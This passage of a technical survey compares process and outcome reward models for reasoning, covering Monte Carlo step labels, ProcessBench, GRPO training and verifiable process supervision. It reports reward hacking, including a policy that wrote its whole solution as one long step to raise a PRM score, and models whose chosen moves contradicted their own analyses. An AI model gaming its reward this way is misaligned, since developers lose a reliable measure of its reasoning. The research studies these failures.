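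The generative PRM tolerated corrupted labels much better, but the way the team built its training data hurt its performance. Another model wrote the example critiques, and the team kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. A critique for the ORM had to match one label, while a critique for the PRM had to match every step label up to the first mistake, which was rare for long solutions. This left the generative PRM with 94,156 examples, compared with the ORM's 171,780, and too few of its examples were long. Relabelling the steps with a stronger model and relaxing the filter kept more examples but did not improve the results, so this explanation is also incomplete.

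The move from mathematics to 14 subjects therefore also changed the source of the step labels and the way solutions were chosen. The solutions were now ordinary samples from a Llama model instead of the convincing wrong answers selected for PRM800K. OpenAI's researchers had expected PRM800K's selection to hurt an ORM, so ordinary samples removed that disadvantage, while machine labels put the PRM at a disadvantage. Either change could have erased the PRM's lead even if the new subjects had no effect.

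## Step labels computed from final answers

A language model labelled the steps in Lee and colleagues' 14 subjects by reading them. A cheaper method computes the labels from final answers instead. A model completes a solution several times from a given step, and a program counts how often the completions reach the right answer. That count becomes the step's label. Because every step has its own label, researchers usually call this process supervision and call a model trained on these labels a PRM. But the procedure checks only final answers against the answer key, so its labels can replace a reader's only to the extent that a step's effect on the answer matches the step's validity.

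### Value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has standard names for the quantities these labels estimate. Fix a policy μ that will finish the solution, and let *s* be the problem plus the steps written so far. The *value* of *s* is the chance of success from there:

*V*(*s*) = the probability that μ, continuing from *s*, reaches the right answer.

If the next step is *a*, its *Q-value*, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the same probability once *a* is in place. Its *advantage* is the change that the step makes:

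*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

Suppose μ solves a problem with probability 0.5. The first step of a three-step solution raises that probability to 0.75, the second lowers it to 0.25, and the third states the answer, which is correct.

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 3 (states the right answer) | 0.25 | 1.00 | +0.75 |

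The advantages add up to 0.5, which is the outcome reward of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.5. If the answer had been wrong, the third advantage would have been −0.25 and the total −0.5, which is the outcome reward of 0 minus 0.5. The values in between always cancel, so advantages divide the outcome reward among the steps, but their total depends only on the final answer and the starting chance.

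The second step may have lost 0.5 because it contains an arithmetic error that μ repairs a quarter of the time, or because it is a valid substitution that leads to algebra μ usually gets wrong. A reader would mark the step wrong in the first case and right in the second, but its advantage is the same in both. Likewise, the third step gains 0.75 whether the solution recovered properly or a second error cancelled the first.

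### When totals are enough to learn from

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much more data a learner needs when it sees only outcomes. In their set-up, a task has *H* steps and each step has a hidden reward. Process data list every step's reward, while outcome data list only the total,

*R* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_H.

The learner has *n* recorded attempts, all by one policy, and cannot collect more. Jia and colleagues assume that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and that the true reward function is among the *m* candidates the learner considers. They also need the data to cover what a new policy might do. They measure coverage with a coefficient *C*, the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes that action in that state to how often the recorded policy did.

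The method is simple. The learner finds the step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals, fills in the missing rewards, and then runs any algorithm designed for process data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating how well a policy performs is at most a constant times

√(*H*³ × *C* × log(*m*/δ) / *n*).

In the proof, it is enough for the old data to cover individual steps, because many different attempts pass through the same state. A fit can match the totals while overrating one step and underrating another, and a new policy might take the overrated step without the other. But if the errors before a shared state varied from one attempt to another, they could not all cancel the errors after it, and the totals would fit badly. Covering complete attempts would be much harder. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make its preferred move at each of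 20 steps, some complete attempts are about a million (2²⁰) times as likely under the new policy, so the old data would contain almost none of them.

In this sense, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon". The data requirement grows with a power of the number of steps instead of exponentially, but that power can still be large. For 20 steps, *H*³ is 8,000, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether it can be reduced.

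Written reasoning also fits the coverage assumption poorly. A language model's state is all the text so far, so two attempts that begin differently never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when they analyse a related training algorithm, that step coverage then essentially becomes coverage of whole attempts, and the factor of a million can return. Standard guarantees for process data use the same coefficient, so the comparison between the two kinds of data may still hold, but there is less assurance that either kind is sufficient.

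A bigger limitation for our purposes is the definition of *R* as the sum of the step rewards. If the step rewards measure validity, the total reflects how many steps are valid, and a program that checks only the final answer cannot compute it. If the total is instead 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, every step before the last can have a reward of zero, and Tyrion's garbled face-mask solution receives the full reward. The theorem does not show in either case that checking answers teaches a model to write valid steps. Jia and colleagues mention in passing that process supervision can correct mistakes in solutions that reach the right answer, but their formal results do not represent such mistakes.

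Their other main result concerns rewards computed by finishing solutions. If *J*(π) is the average outcome reward of a policy π, then for any choice of μ,

average total advantage of π = *J*(π) − *J*(μ).

Since *J*(μ) does not depend on π, the policy that maximises the advantages also maximises the outcome. Jia and colleagues conclude that advantages are a sound process reward, whichever policy finishes the solutions. This is a strong guarantee for someone who only wants right answers, and step-by-step rewards may make learning easier in practice. But it also means that exact advantages are higher for garbled steps than for clean ones if the garbled steps lead to the right answer more often.

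Jia and colleagues show with a counterexample that Q-values do not have this guarantee. A learner first chooses between branches B and C. In B, the good move gives a reward of 1 and the bad move gives 0. In C, the good move gives 2/3 and the bad move gives 1/2. The policy μ chooses B and would make the bad move in either branch, so the Q-value is 0 for choosing B and 1/2 for choosing C.

| Route, with the good move at the end | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
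|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner rewarded with Q-values picks C and loses a third of a point. The Q-value for entering C already includes the reward μ would get there, and the next Q-value includes the reward from C again.

### Labelling a step by finishing the solution

The best-known automatic step labels are estimates of Q-values. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A model they call the completer writes *N* continuations from the step. If *k* of them end in the right answer, then

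soft label = *k* / *N*

hard label = 1 if *k* is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

These are called *Monte Carlo step labels*, named after the technique of estimating a probability by random sampling. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems without human marking.

The labels can be wrong in both directions, as some invented cases show:

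| Step | Valid? | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 2 days in a day", before 6 × 2 = 12 | No | 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| An arithmetic slip that the completer occasionally notices | No | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| A sound substitution that leads to an integral the completer cannot do | Yes | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

Hard labels are especially lenient. The second step in the three-step example had a value of 0.25, so all eight continuations fail only about 10% of the time (0.75⁸). The other 90% of the time, the step gets a hard label of 1, even if it contains an arithmetic error. Using more continuations makes hard labels more lenient still. A step with a value of 0.05 gets a hard label of 1 about a third of the time with eight continuations and 96% of the time with 64.

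Wang and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared their marks with the computed labels. With four continuations, hard labels matched the marks 86% of the time. As the number of continuations grew, hard labels matched less often, which the team attributes to false positives, while soft labels kept getting closer to the marks. The team still trained on hard labels because they were convenient and produced PRMs that performed about as well as those trained on soft labels.

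The 86% figure came from a 70-billion-parameter completer, but a 7-billion-parameter one labelled the training data. The figure also came from grade-school problems, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer and a decent completer can reach the right answer from most valid partial solutions. For harder problems, *ProcessBench* raises the concerns that the labels depend heavily on the completer, so they may not suit another model's solutions, and that models often reach right answers after making mistakes.

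The method worked well when judged by final answers. Choosing among 256 solutions that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote to each MATH problem, the PRM picked one with the right answer for 44.5% of problems and the ORM for 40.4%. A PRM trained on Wang and colleagues' labels also did better on MATH than one trained on PRM800K's human labels. They suggest this was because their dataset was four times larger and came from models similar to the ones they tested, while GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K.

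The PRM's win over the ORM is not evidence for process supervision, because both reward models learned from the answer key alone and no one judged the steps. The ORM's label for a five-step solution used one answer check, while the PRM's labels used up to forty more. The result suggests that a better estimate of value helps in picking right answers, which is a different claim from Lightman and colleagues'.

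Using the PRM as a reward in reinforcement learning also raised the GSM8K accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1%. So the failure that Jia and colleagues constructed for Q-values evidently does not always occur.

### Correct steps and useful steps

An ORM can estimate value without any extra continuations. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, give a short proof. Suppose a model predicts, at every point in a solution, whether the final answer will be right, and training minimises the squared error. If an opening occurs in *n* training solutions and *k* of them end correctly, a prediction *v* for that opening has a total error of

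*k*(1 − *v*)² + (*n* − *k*)*v*².

The error is smallest at *v* = *k*/*n*, the share of solutions with this opening that succeed. This is the same kind of fraction as a soft label. In practice most long openings occur only once, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. DeepMind's ORM also learned from outcome labels copied to every step, and its scores came to resemble step labels.

Value and validity often differ in the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers to make 24. With 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step "4 − 3 = 1" is correct, but it leaves 1, 1 and 2, which cannot make 24. A program can check both whether a step is valid and whether it can lead to a solution, so Yu and colleagues had reliable labels for both validity and value. The two agreed on 56.9% of steps, compared with 98.6% in GSM8K, where they used GPT-4's labels.

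The next experiment used reward models to guide a search. At each point, the policy proposed 20 next steps and continued from the one the reward model rated best. Search guided by the PRM trained on correctness solved 6.0% of the problems, compared with 76.7% for the outcome-trained model and 72.7% for a PRM trained to require steps that were both correct and useful. Labels that ignore where a step leads are nearly useless for guiding this search. It therefore makes sense to estimate a step's value, but problems arise when people treat that estimate as a measure of the step's validity.

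The ORM also beat the PRM trained on correctness, though by a much smaller margin, when the reward models chose among complete solutions. The ORM found a right answer 65.3% of the time with 20 solutions and 95.3% with 100, against 60.3% and 93.3% for the PRM. Yu and colleagues found that some solutions in the data had wrong intermediate steps but right answers. The PRMs rejected these solutions and the ORM accepted them, which helps the ORM on a test that checks only the answer.

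They don't report how many shortcuts there were, and the five-point gap with 20 solutions is no larger than the variation between runs. The shortcuts may also be fairly harmless in this task. The checker requires a final equation that equals 24 and uses each number once, so anyone can verify the result without trusting the steps, which they can't necessarily do with a proof or a medical diagnosis.

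### Two tests that rank the same labels differently

The Qwen team, in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained PRMs on step labels from different sources. The PRMs it compared all had 7 billion parameters and the same starting model. The team tested them on best-of-8, averaged over seven benchmarks, and on finding the mistakes in *ProcessBench*.

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. For each, the PRM must identify the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. People with doctoral-level mathematical expertise set the correct labels, with reference solutions to help them. They kept a solution only when three annotators agreed, out of at most five, and discarded about 30%, so the benchmark probably lacks some of the most debatable cases. If *E* is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the first wrong step and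 *C* is the share of flawless solutions it passes, the score is

F1 = 2 × *E* × *C* / (*E* + *C*).

A PRM that approves everything gets *E* = 0 and therefore an F1 of 0.

| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench average | GSM8K part | Omni-MATH part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
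| Language model reading Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The last three rows rank in reverse order on best-of-8 and ProcessBench. A team that looked only at best-of-8 would choose Monte Carlo labels and get the PRM that is worst of the three at finding mistakes.

However, the best-of-8 scores deserve less trust than the ProcessBench scores because they hardly distinguish the four PRMs. They differ by only 1.6 points, and all are below the 66.2 scored by simple majority voting, while the ProcessBench scores differ by 27.6 points. The reversal also doesn't hold for every PRM, since the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data came last on both tests.

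The human labels also came with different problems and solutions, so the fairest comparison is between the middle two rows, where only the source of the labels changed. Labels made by reading the steps raised the ProcessBench average by 6.4 points and lowered the best-of-8 score by 0.6. The ProcessBench difference varied with difficulty, and Monte Carlo labels were 13 points better on GSM8K but 16 points worse on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. We would expect this pattern if value tracks validity only while the completer can solve most of the problems.

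On OlympiadBench, another hard set, the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels passed 41.3% of the flawless solutions, compared with 97.1% for the PRM trained on the language model's labels. The Monte Carlo PRM may have learned to rate sound steps in difficult problems as bad, because continuations from such steps often fail. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data, by contrast, passed 93.8% of the flawless solutions but found the mistake in only 7.4% of the flawed ones.

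More data didn't help much. Monte Carlo labels for six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems still gave a ProcessBench average of 40.2. The team also tried requiring more than one, two or up to seven successful continuations out of eight before calling a step correct, but results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose. Stricter thresholds presumably mark too many correct steps as wrong, although the lenient hard label does mark some incorrect steps as correct.

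Checking the Monte Carlo labels against those from a language model that read the steps did help. The team kept a solution only if both methods placed the first mistake at the same step, so the remaining labels reflected a judgement of the steps themselves, which the unfiltered Monte Carlo labels lacked. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived, and a PRM trained on them roughly matched the one trained on all of the language model's labels. The team used this filter for the PRMs it eventually released, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

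### PRMs that mostly score the answer

ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. They are the clearest test of whether a PRM judges steps, because the final answer gives no warning. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports how often several PRMs located the mistake:

| PRM | Omni-MATH (259 cases) | Average over four sets |
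|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Math-Shepherd's data | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 7B, human labels | 28.2% | 38.2% |
| Qwen 7B, filtered labels | 56.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 72B, filtered labels | 64.5% | 58.1% |

The averages are not very reliable, because the GSM8K set has only seven cases but counts as much as the others. The Omni-MATH result is more reliable. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the mistake in about three of the 259 solutions there. Its training labels marked each step by whether a right answer could follow, and these solutions all reached the right answer despite the mistake. Every other published PRM the team tested, except its own filtered ones, averaged below 28%.

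The team also checked which step of a solution PRMs scored lowest. Under either the product or the minimum rule, the lowest step score strongly affects which solution is chosen. For four published PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. If it were equally likely to fall on any step of an eight-step solution, the figure would be 12.5%. The team's filtered PRMs scored the final step lowest much less often.

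The Qwen team interprets this as a drift from process to outcome, caused by developers tuning their PRMs for best-of-N. Tuning may contribute, but the training labels could explain the pattern just as well, because three of the four PRMs (Math-Shepherd's and the two called EurusPRM) were trained from the start on signals derived from final answers. A low last score can also be legitimate, since an earlier mistake often leads to a wrong final answer. The 40% figure is suggestive mainly because it agrees with the poor detection rates.

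Value estimates also need a different method for combining step scores into one score. Multiplying the scores makes sense when each is the chance that a step is valid, but not when each is a value estimate. In the three-step example, the values after each step are 0.75, 0.25 and 1, and their product is about 0.19, even though the answer is right. The last value, 1, already accounts for the whole solution.

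On best-of-8, the choice of rule was enough to change which labels looked better:

| Labels for the 7B PRM | Last score | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| People (PRM800K) | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |

When ranking solutions by the last step's score, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels does 0.7 points better than the one trained on human labels, but it does 0.7 points worse when ranking by the minimum step score. The team recommends the last score for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but Math-Shepherd's published PRM did slightly better with the minimum, so the rule isn't reliable. Using only the last score also makes a PRM function as an ORM, which the team concedes departs from the original purpose of PRMs.

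An ORM can compete with these PRMs at finding mistakes. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter outcome model, which scored each solution step by step for this test, reached 38.9 on ProcessBench. Math-Shepherd's PRM reached 31.5, though it was about a tenth of the size. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tests outcome-trained reward models on the same benchmark. One version of the test measures how much the score changes from the end of one step to the end of the next, which estimates the step's advantage.

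### Step-level scores in 2026

PRMs have become much better at finding mistakes since Math-Shepherd. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, published a comparison in November 2026 that covers ProcessBench and PRMBench, a second step-level benchmark, which scores simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. Their tables supply these figures, except for Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM, which they left out and whose score comes from the Qwen team:

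| Model | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen 7B, human labels | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| GPRM, 14B | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 78.3 | – |
| o1-mini, prompted to find the mistake | 87.9 | 68.8 |

GPRM is the best PRM in its own paper's comparison, but on ProcessBench it scores below a larger PRM from early 2025. Both score well below o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 that wasn't trained specifically for the task. On PRMBench, GPRM scores higher than o1-mini, so we can't tell from either benchmark alone which of the two judges steps better.

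GPRM was trained on a stronger model's analyses of deliberately inserted errors and on difficult examples from PRM800K. It writes an analysis before each verdict and receives the later steps as well as the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues report that access to later steps reduced the share of cases in which it misplaced the first mistake from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because it stopped penalising detours that the solution later justified. However, the later steps include the final answer, which could influence the PRM's verdicts.

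Labels that depend on the answer key can also improve on Monte Carlo labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) rewards steps that move a model towards the known right answer. Its PRM beat one trained with Monte Carlo labels on all four parts of ProcessBench, and by 21.87% overall on PRMBench. Monte Carlo labels are therefore weak partly because the estimate is weak, and better use of the same answer key can recover some of the lost performance.

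A PRM trained without human labels may still rely on a model's reading of the solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a PRM that learns without step labels by distilling a language model's own ability to evaluate solutions.

These substitutes have not yet made step annotations redundant. In the ProcessBench comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), a PRM trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1. The paper's method beat Qwen's PRM on the MATH part, but Qwen's PRM, which used additional large-scale process supervision, had the best overall score.

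## Reinforcement learning with answer rewards and step rewards

Reinforcement learning uses the reward to update the policy, so a flaw in the reward can affect everything the policy generates afterwards. Using a reward model only to pick the best of several finished solutions does not change the policy. Developers of reasoning models mostly use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each solution, usually by its final answer alone.

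A common algorithm for this is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The policy writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each solution *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. Its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

This advantage compares whole solutions with each other, unlike the advantage of a single step. The update makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Clipping limits how far one update can move the probability of any token, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model.

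If 4 of 16 solutions have the right answer, each of those has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Every token in a solution is assigned that solution's advantage. If Tyrion's garbled face-mask solution were among the four, the update would reinforce "there are 2 days in a day" as strongly as the correct multiplication.

If every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. When each of *G* solutions is right with probability *p*, this happens with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, it happens to about 44% of groups of 16. Step rewards could help because some wrong solutions get further than others.

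### Why DeepSeek left PRMs out

DeepSeek used GRPO to train a model called R1-Zero directly from a base model, with no examples of human reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

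DeepSeek had also tried PRMs, and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the policy raises its score without getting better at the task, and retraining the PRM takes computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek thought PRMs were good for reranking solutions and guiding a search, but that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the extra computation they required.

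This account describes practical experience and gives no figures, and DeepSeek adds that its failures do not show that PRMs cannot work. The objection about hacking also applies to learned outcome models, which DeepSeek also kept out of its reasoning rewards. The objection is weaker against a program that checks steps. DeepSeek did eventually reward one property of the trace, its language. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained its successor, R1, with a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance.

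A few months later, *Stop Summation* (2025) still described successful uses of PRMs in this kind of training as limited and named reward hacking as a key challenge. In the same project, PURE, Cheng, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B under three reward setups. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 49.3% with a PRM alone, 48.3% with answer checks alone and 53.3% with both.

The PRM-only figure comes from a point in training before hacking began. *Logs of PURE* describes one form of hacking, in which the baseline happened to favour solutions with fewer steps and the policy ended up writing its whole solution as one extremely long step. Cheng and colleagues found that checking answers on only a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable for 500 training steps.

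The four-point lead of the combined reward is less certain than it looks. With 8,000 training problems, the model trained on the combined reward scored 48.3% when the team supplied reference answers for 80 of them, 53.3% with 800 and 50.9% with all 8,000. More answers are unlikely to hurt, so some of this range is probably noise. Most of the gap between the last two scores comes from one benchmark, AMC. Its scores move in steps of 2.5 points, so it seems to have only 40 questions.

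The quality of the step scores also remains a problem. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe these scores as often noisy, but they also argue that answer rewards fail to credit the correct early steps of a solution that later goes wrong.

### Five rewards for one small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, ran what looks like the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, on GSM8K with GRPO. The training settings were the same each time, with five solutions per problem, and only the reward changed:

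process reward = steps that match a reference calculation / total steps

outcome reward = 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise

total reward = λ × process reward + (1 − λ) × outcome reward.

The process reward also carries a penalty for any solution with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference solution. Accuracy on the 1,319 test problems was as follows:

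| Reward | λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | 1 | 63.73% |
| Mostly process | 0.9 | 61.10% |
| Equal blend | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| Mostly outcome | 0.1 | 49.30% |
| Outcome only | 0 | 53.75% |
| No training | – | 33.13% |

Process rewards appear to win by ten points. Palandye and colleagues' abstract adds that the process-only model's traces had higher step validity and stayed closer to the reference length. Their own measurements on 45 test questions contradict both claims. The intervals here are 95% Wilson intervals, which show the uncertainty that comes from using so few questions:

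| Model | Valid traces | 95% interval | Deviation from reference length | Share of steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.56 | 0.41–0.69 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Process only | 0.22 | 0.13–0.36 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
| Outcome only | 0.40 | 0.27–0.55 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| Mostly process (λ = 0.9) | 0.60 | 0.45–0.73 | 3.49 | 0.84 |

The process-only model had the fewest valid traces and the largest length deviation. Its interval for validity lies below those of the untrained model and the 0.9 blend but overlaps the outcome-only model's, so the ranking of the process-only and outcome-only models is uncertain. The process-only model also had the lowest share of steps matching the reference, even though its reward was meant to increase roughly that share. Palandye and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that process rewards "can destabilize reasoning trajectories". They used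 GPT-4o to classify errors, and it often flagged contradictions in the process-only model's long solutions.

So the process reward may have produced more right answers and worse reasoning, the reverse of what people usually expect. But this reward only compares numbers and doesn't judge the reasoning. Tyrion's garbled solution would earn full marks because it contains the two calculations the problem needs, 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12.

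The process reward also contains a lot of outcome information. The last calculation in a GSM8K reference solution normally produces the answer, so a model trained on "process only" is still rewarded for reaching it. More than half of the test problems have only two or three reference steps, so the final calculation is a half or a third of the steps to match.

The process reward also has three features that the outcome reward lacks: a length penalty, the use of intermediate numbers from human-written solutions, and partial credit. For a problem that the model solves one time in ten, a group of five attempts gives no signal under the outcome reward 59% of the time, whereas fractional scores will usually differ. The comparison between the process-only and outcome-only models therefore measures the combined effect of all these differences. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from judging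 steps and how much would have come from any reward with finer gradations.

The gains over the untrained model are even harder to interpret, because that model scored 33.13% by answering directly, without writing steps. Some of the 16 to 31 points that training seems to add may come from writing out a solution. The traces in the table's top row must come from a different set-up, since a model that answers directly produces no trace to judge.

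Palandye and colleagues also report CoT-Pass@1, which they define by whether the trace leads to a correct final answer, although the name suggests that it assesses the chain of thought. Its values (0.33, 0.64, 0.54 and 0.61) are the accuracies rounded.

With one solution for each of the 1,319 problems, the process-only accuracy can't be 63.73%, because 840 right answers would make 63.68% and 841 would make 63.76%. The outcome-only accuracy of 53.75% is possible, since it matches 709 right answers. The 63.73% may be a copying error. However, Palandye and colleagues took their accuracies from a field in the training software whose name ends in "reward/mean@1". If that field averaged the reward used in training, the process-only figure would include partial credit for wrong answers and wouldn't be an accuracy. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

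Each result comes from a single training run. The ten-point gap is far larger than the choice of test questions would explain, but nobody knows how much a second run would differ. Palandye and colleagues call the gap "indicative rather than statistically confirmed". Their suggestion that the two rewards conflict when λ is 0.1 is also tentative, because it rests on a 4.5-point dip in one run.

### Rewards for claims that a program can check

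Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, get much closer to isolating a step reward. Their method, *verifiable process supervision* (VPS), needs intermediate claims that a program can find and check. Their main test is chess. They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 artificial analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis covers three moves and includes claims about, for example, whether a move captures a piece, how the game might continue and how likely the player is to win. The fixed format lets a program extract these claims and check them against the rules or against Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

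The total reward is the sum of a reward for correct formatting, a reward for the chosen move and a weighted average of the scores for the claims. A claimed win rate gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's and none if it is more than 10 points off. Credit falls linearly in between, so an error of 5 points earns about half. During training, the average shifts weight towards the kinds of claim that the model still gets wrong.

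Comparing two models that both started from the fine-tuned version isolates the step signal. One then received only the move and format rewards, and the other also received the claim scores.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Average win-rate error (points) | Move agrees with the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Examples only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 96.1% |
| | Examples, then outcome reward | 53.4% | 45.2 | 72.1% |
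| | Examples, then VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 | 97.8% |
| Llama 8B (R1 distilled) | Examples only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 97.8% |
| | Examples, then outcome reward | 54.1% | 73.2 | 31.2% |
| | Examples, then VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 | 98.5% |

Step rewards hardly changed how often the models found the best move, but they made a large difference to the models' analysis. Without them, the Llama model chose a move that contradicted its own win-rate estimates more than two thirds of the time. Partial credit is a less likely explanation here than in Palandye and colleagues' experiment, because the outcome reward also gave partial credit. It was a separate network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move.

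The measures of reasoning are close to the claims that VPS rewards, so we would expect some improvement on them from any successful training. The win-rate error also counts a missing claim as an error of 100 points, so some of the deterioration under outcome rewards may come from models that stopped stating win rates rather than stating less accurate ones. Omitting win rates is a different failure from misstating them, though it would still be a loss for someone who wants to inspect the analysis.

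Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Accuracy was 76.0% with outcome rewards and 76.3% with VPS. With VPS, 90.5% of arithmetic claims were correct, compared with 65.8% with outcome rewards, and the final answer matched the trace's conclusion 88.9% of the time, compared with 62.1%. The step reward improved the trace but barely changed accuracy, whereas Palandye and colleagues reported a ten-point gain in accuracy on the same problems. The two studies used different models, prompts and rewards, but a result from a comparison with a shared starting point deserves more weight.

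Outcome training slightly raised the rate of correct arithmetic in the GSM8K traces, from 63.8% after the examples to 65.8%, but lowered agreement between the trace and the answer from 82.1% to 62.1%. Whether answer rewards make reasoning "worse" can depend on which of these a researcher measures.

Kim and colleagues also tried using a language model to supply the process reward. During training, GPT-4o-mini scored each chess analysis for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o later gave the model trained on these scores 2.25 and the VPS model 3.42, and Gemini 3 Flash gave them 2.65 and 3.50. The model trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores tended to write informal "thinking-out-loud" text, which Kim and colleagues suspect GPT-4o-mini mistook for careful reasoning.

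This comparison is a useful warning about rewarding style, but it is weaker than the main one. Kim and colleagues report no move accuracy for the judge-trained model. Its informal traces suggest it may not have kept the fixed format that VPS models learned from examples, and the judges' scores for clarity and completeness could reflect that format. Language-model judges also have biases.

Programs can check intermediate claims in chess and arithmetic, but not in most reasoning. Without such a program, step rewards usually have to come from a learned PRM, which carries the risk of reward hacking that DeepSeek described.

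### Keeping the answer check while adding a PRM

*DataPRM*, the reward model in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, scores the steps of a data-analysis agent and can run code to check them. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0 to an irrecoverable error and 0.5 to a mistake that the agent can learn from, such as guessing the wrong column name. In reinforcement learning, the total reward for a solution is

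half the outcome reward + half the average step score.

The outcome also replaces the PRM's score for the last step if the two disagree. In a five-step solution, the outcome therefore supplies half of the reward directly and another tenth through the last step.

Blending the PRM's scores with the outcome reward led to higher accuracy on both benchmarks than the outcome reward alone, including 64.84% on TableBench. The policy's outputs also stayed more varied during training, which may have helped it keep exploring. But there was no process-only model, and the evaluation checked the trained policy's answers but not its steps. With only four solutions per group, many groups must also have had identical outcomes. The step scores would have broken those ties, so again part of the benefit may come from a graded reward.

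*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) addresses the ties. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 45.6% of MATH training problems produced groups with no right answer, and after one pass of GRPO the figure was still 39.9%. VeriGate uses the ordinary answer reward when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and a PRM only when every answer is wrong. In that case, it credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, compared with the group average.

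Agrawal and colleagues tested several versions with parts removed. These are the averages of their scores on six mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 24.8% |
| PRM only, step scores multiplied into one | 10.0% |
| PRM only, separate step scores | 21.7% |
| Answers, with the multiplied PRM score as a fallback | 26.7% |
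| Answers, with separate step scores as a fallback (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

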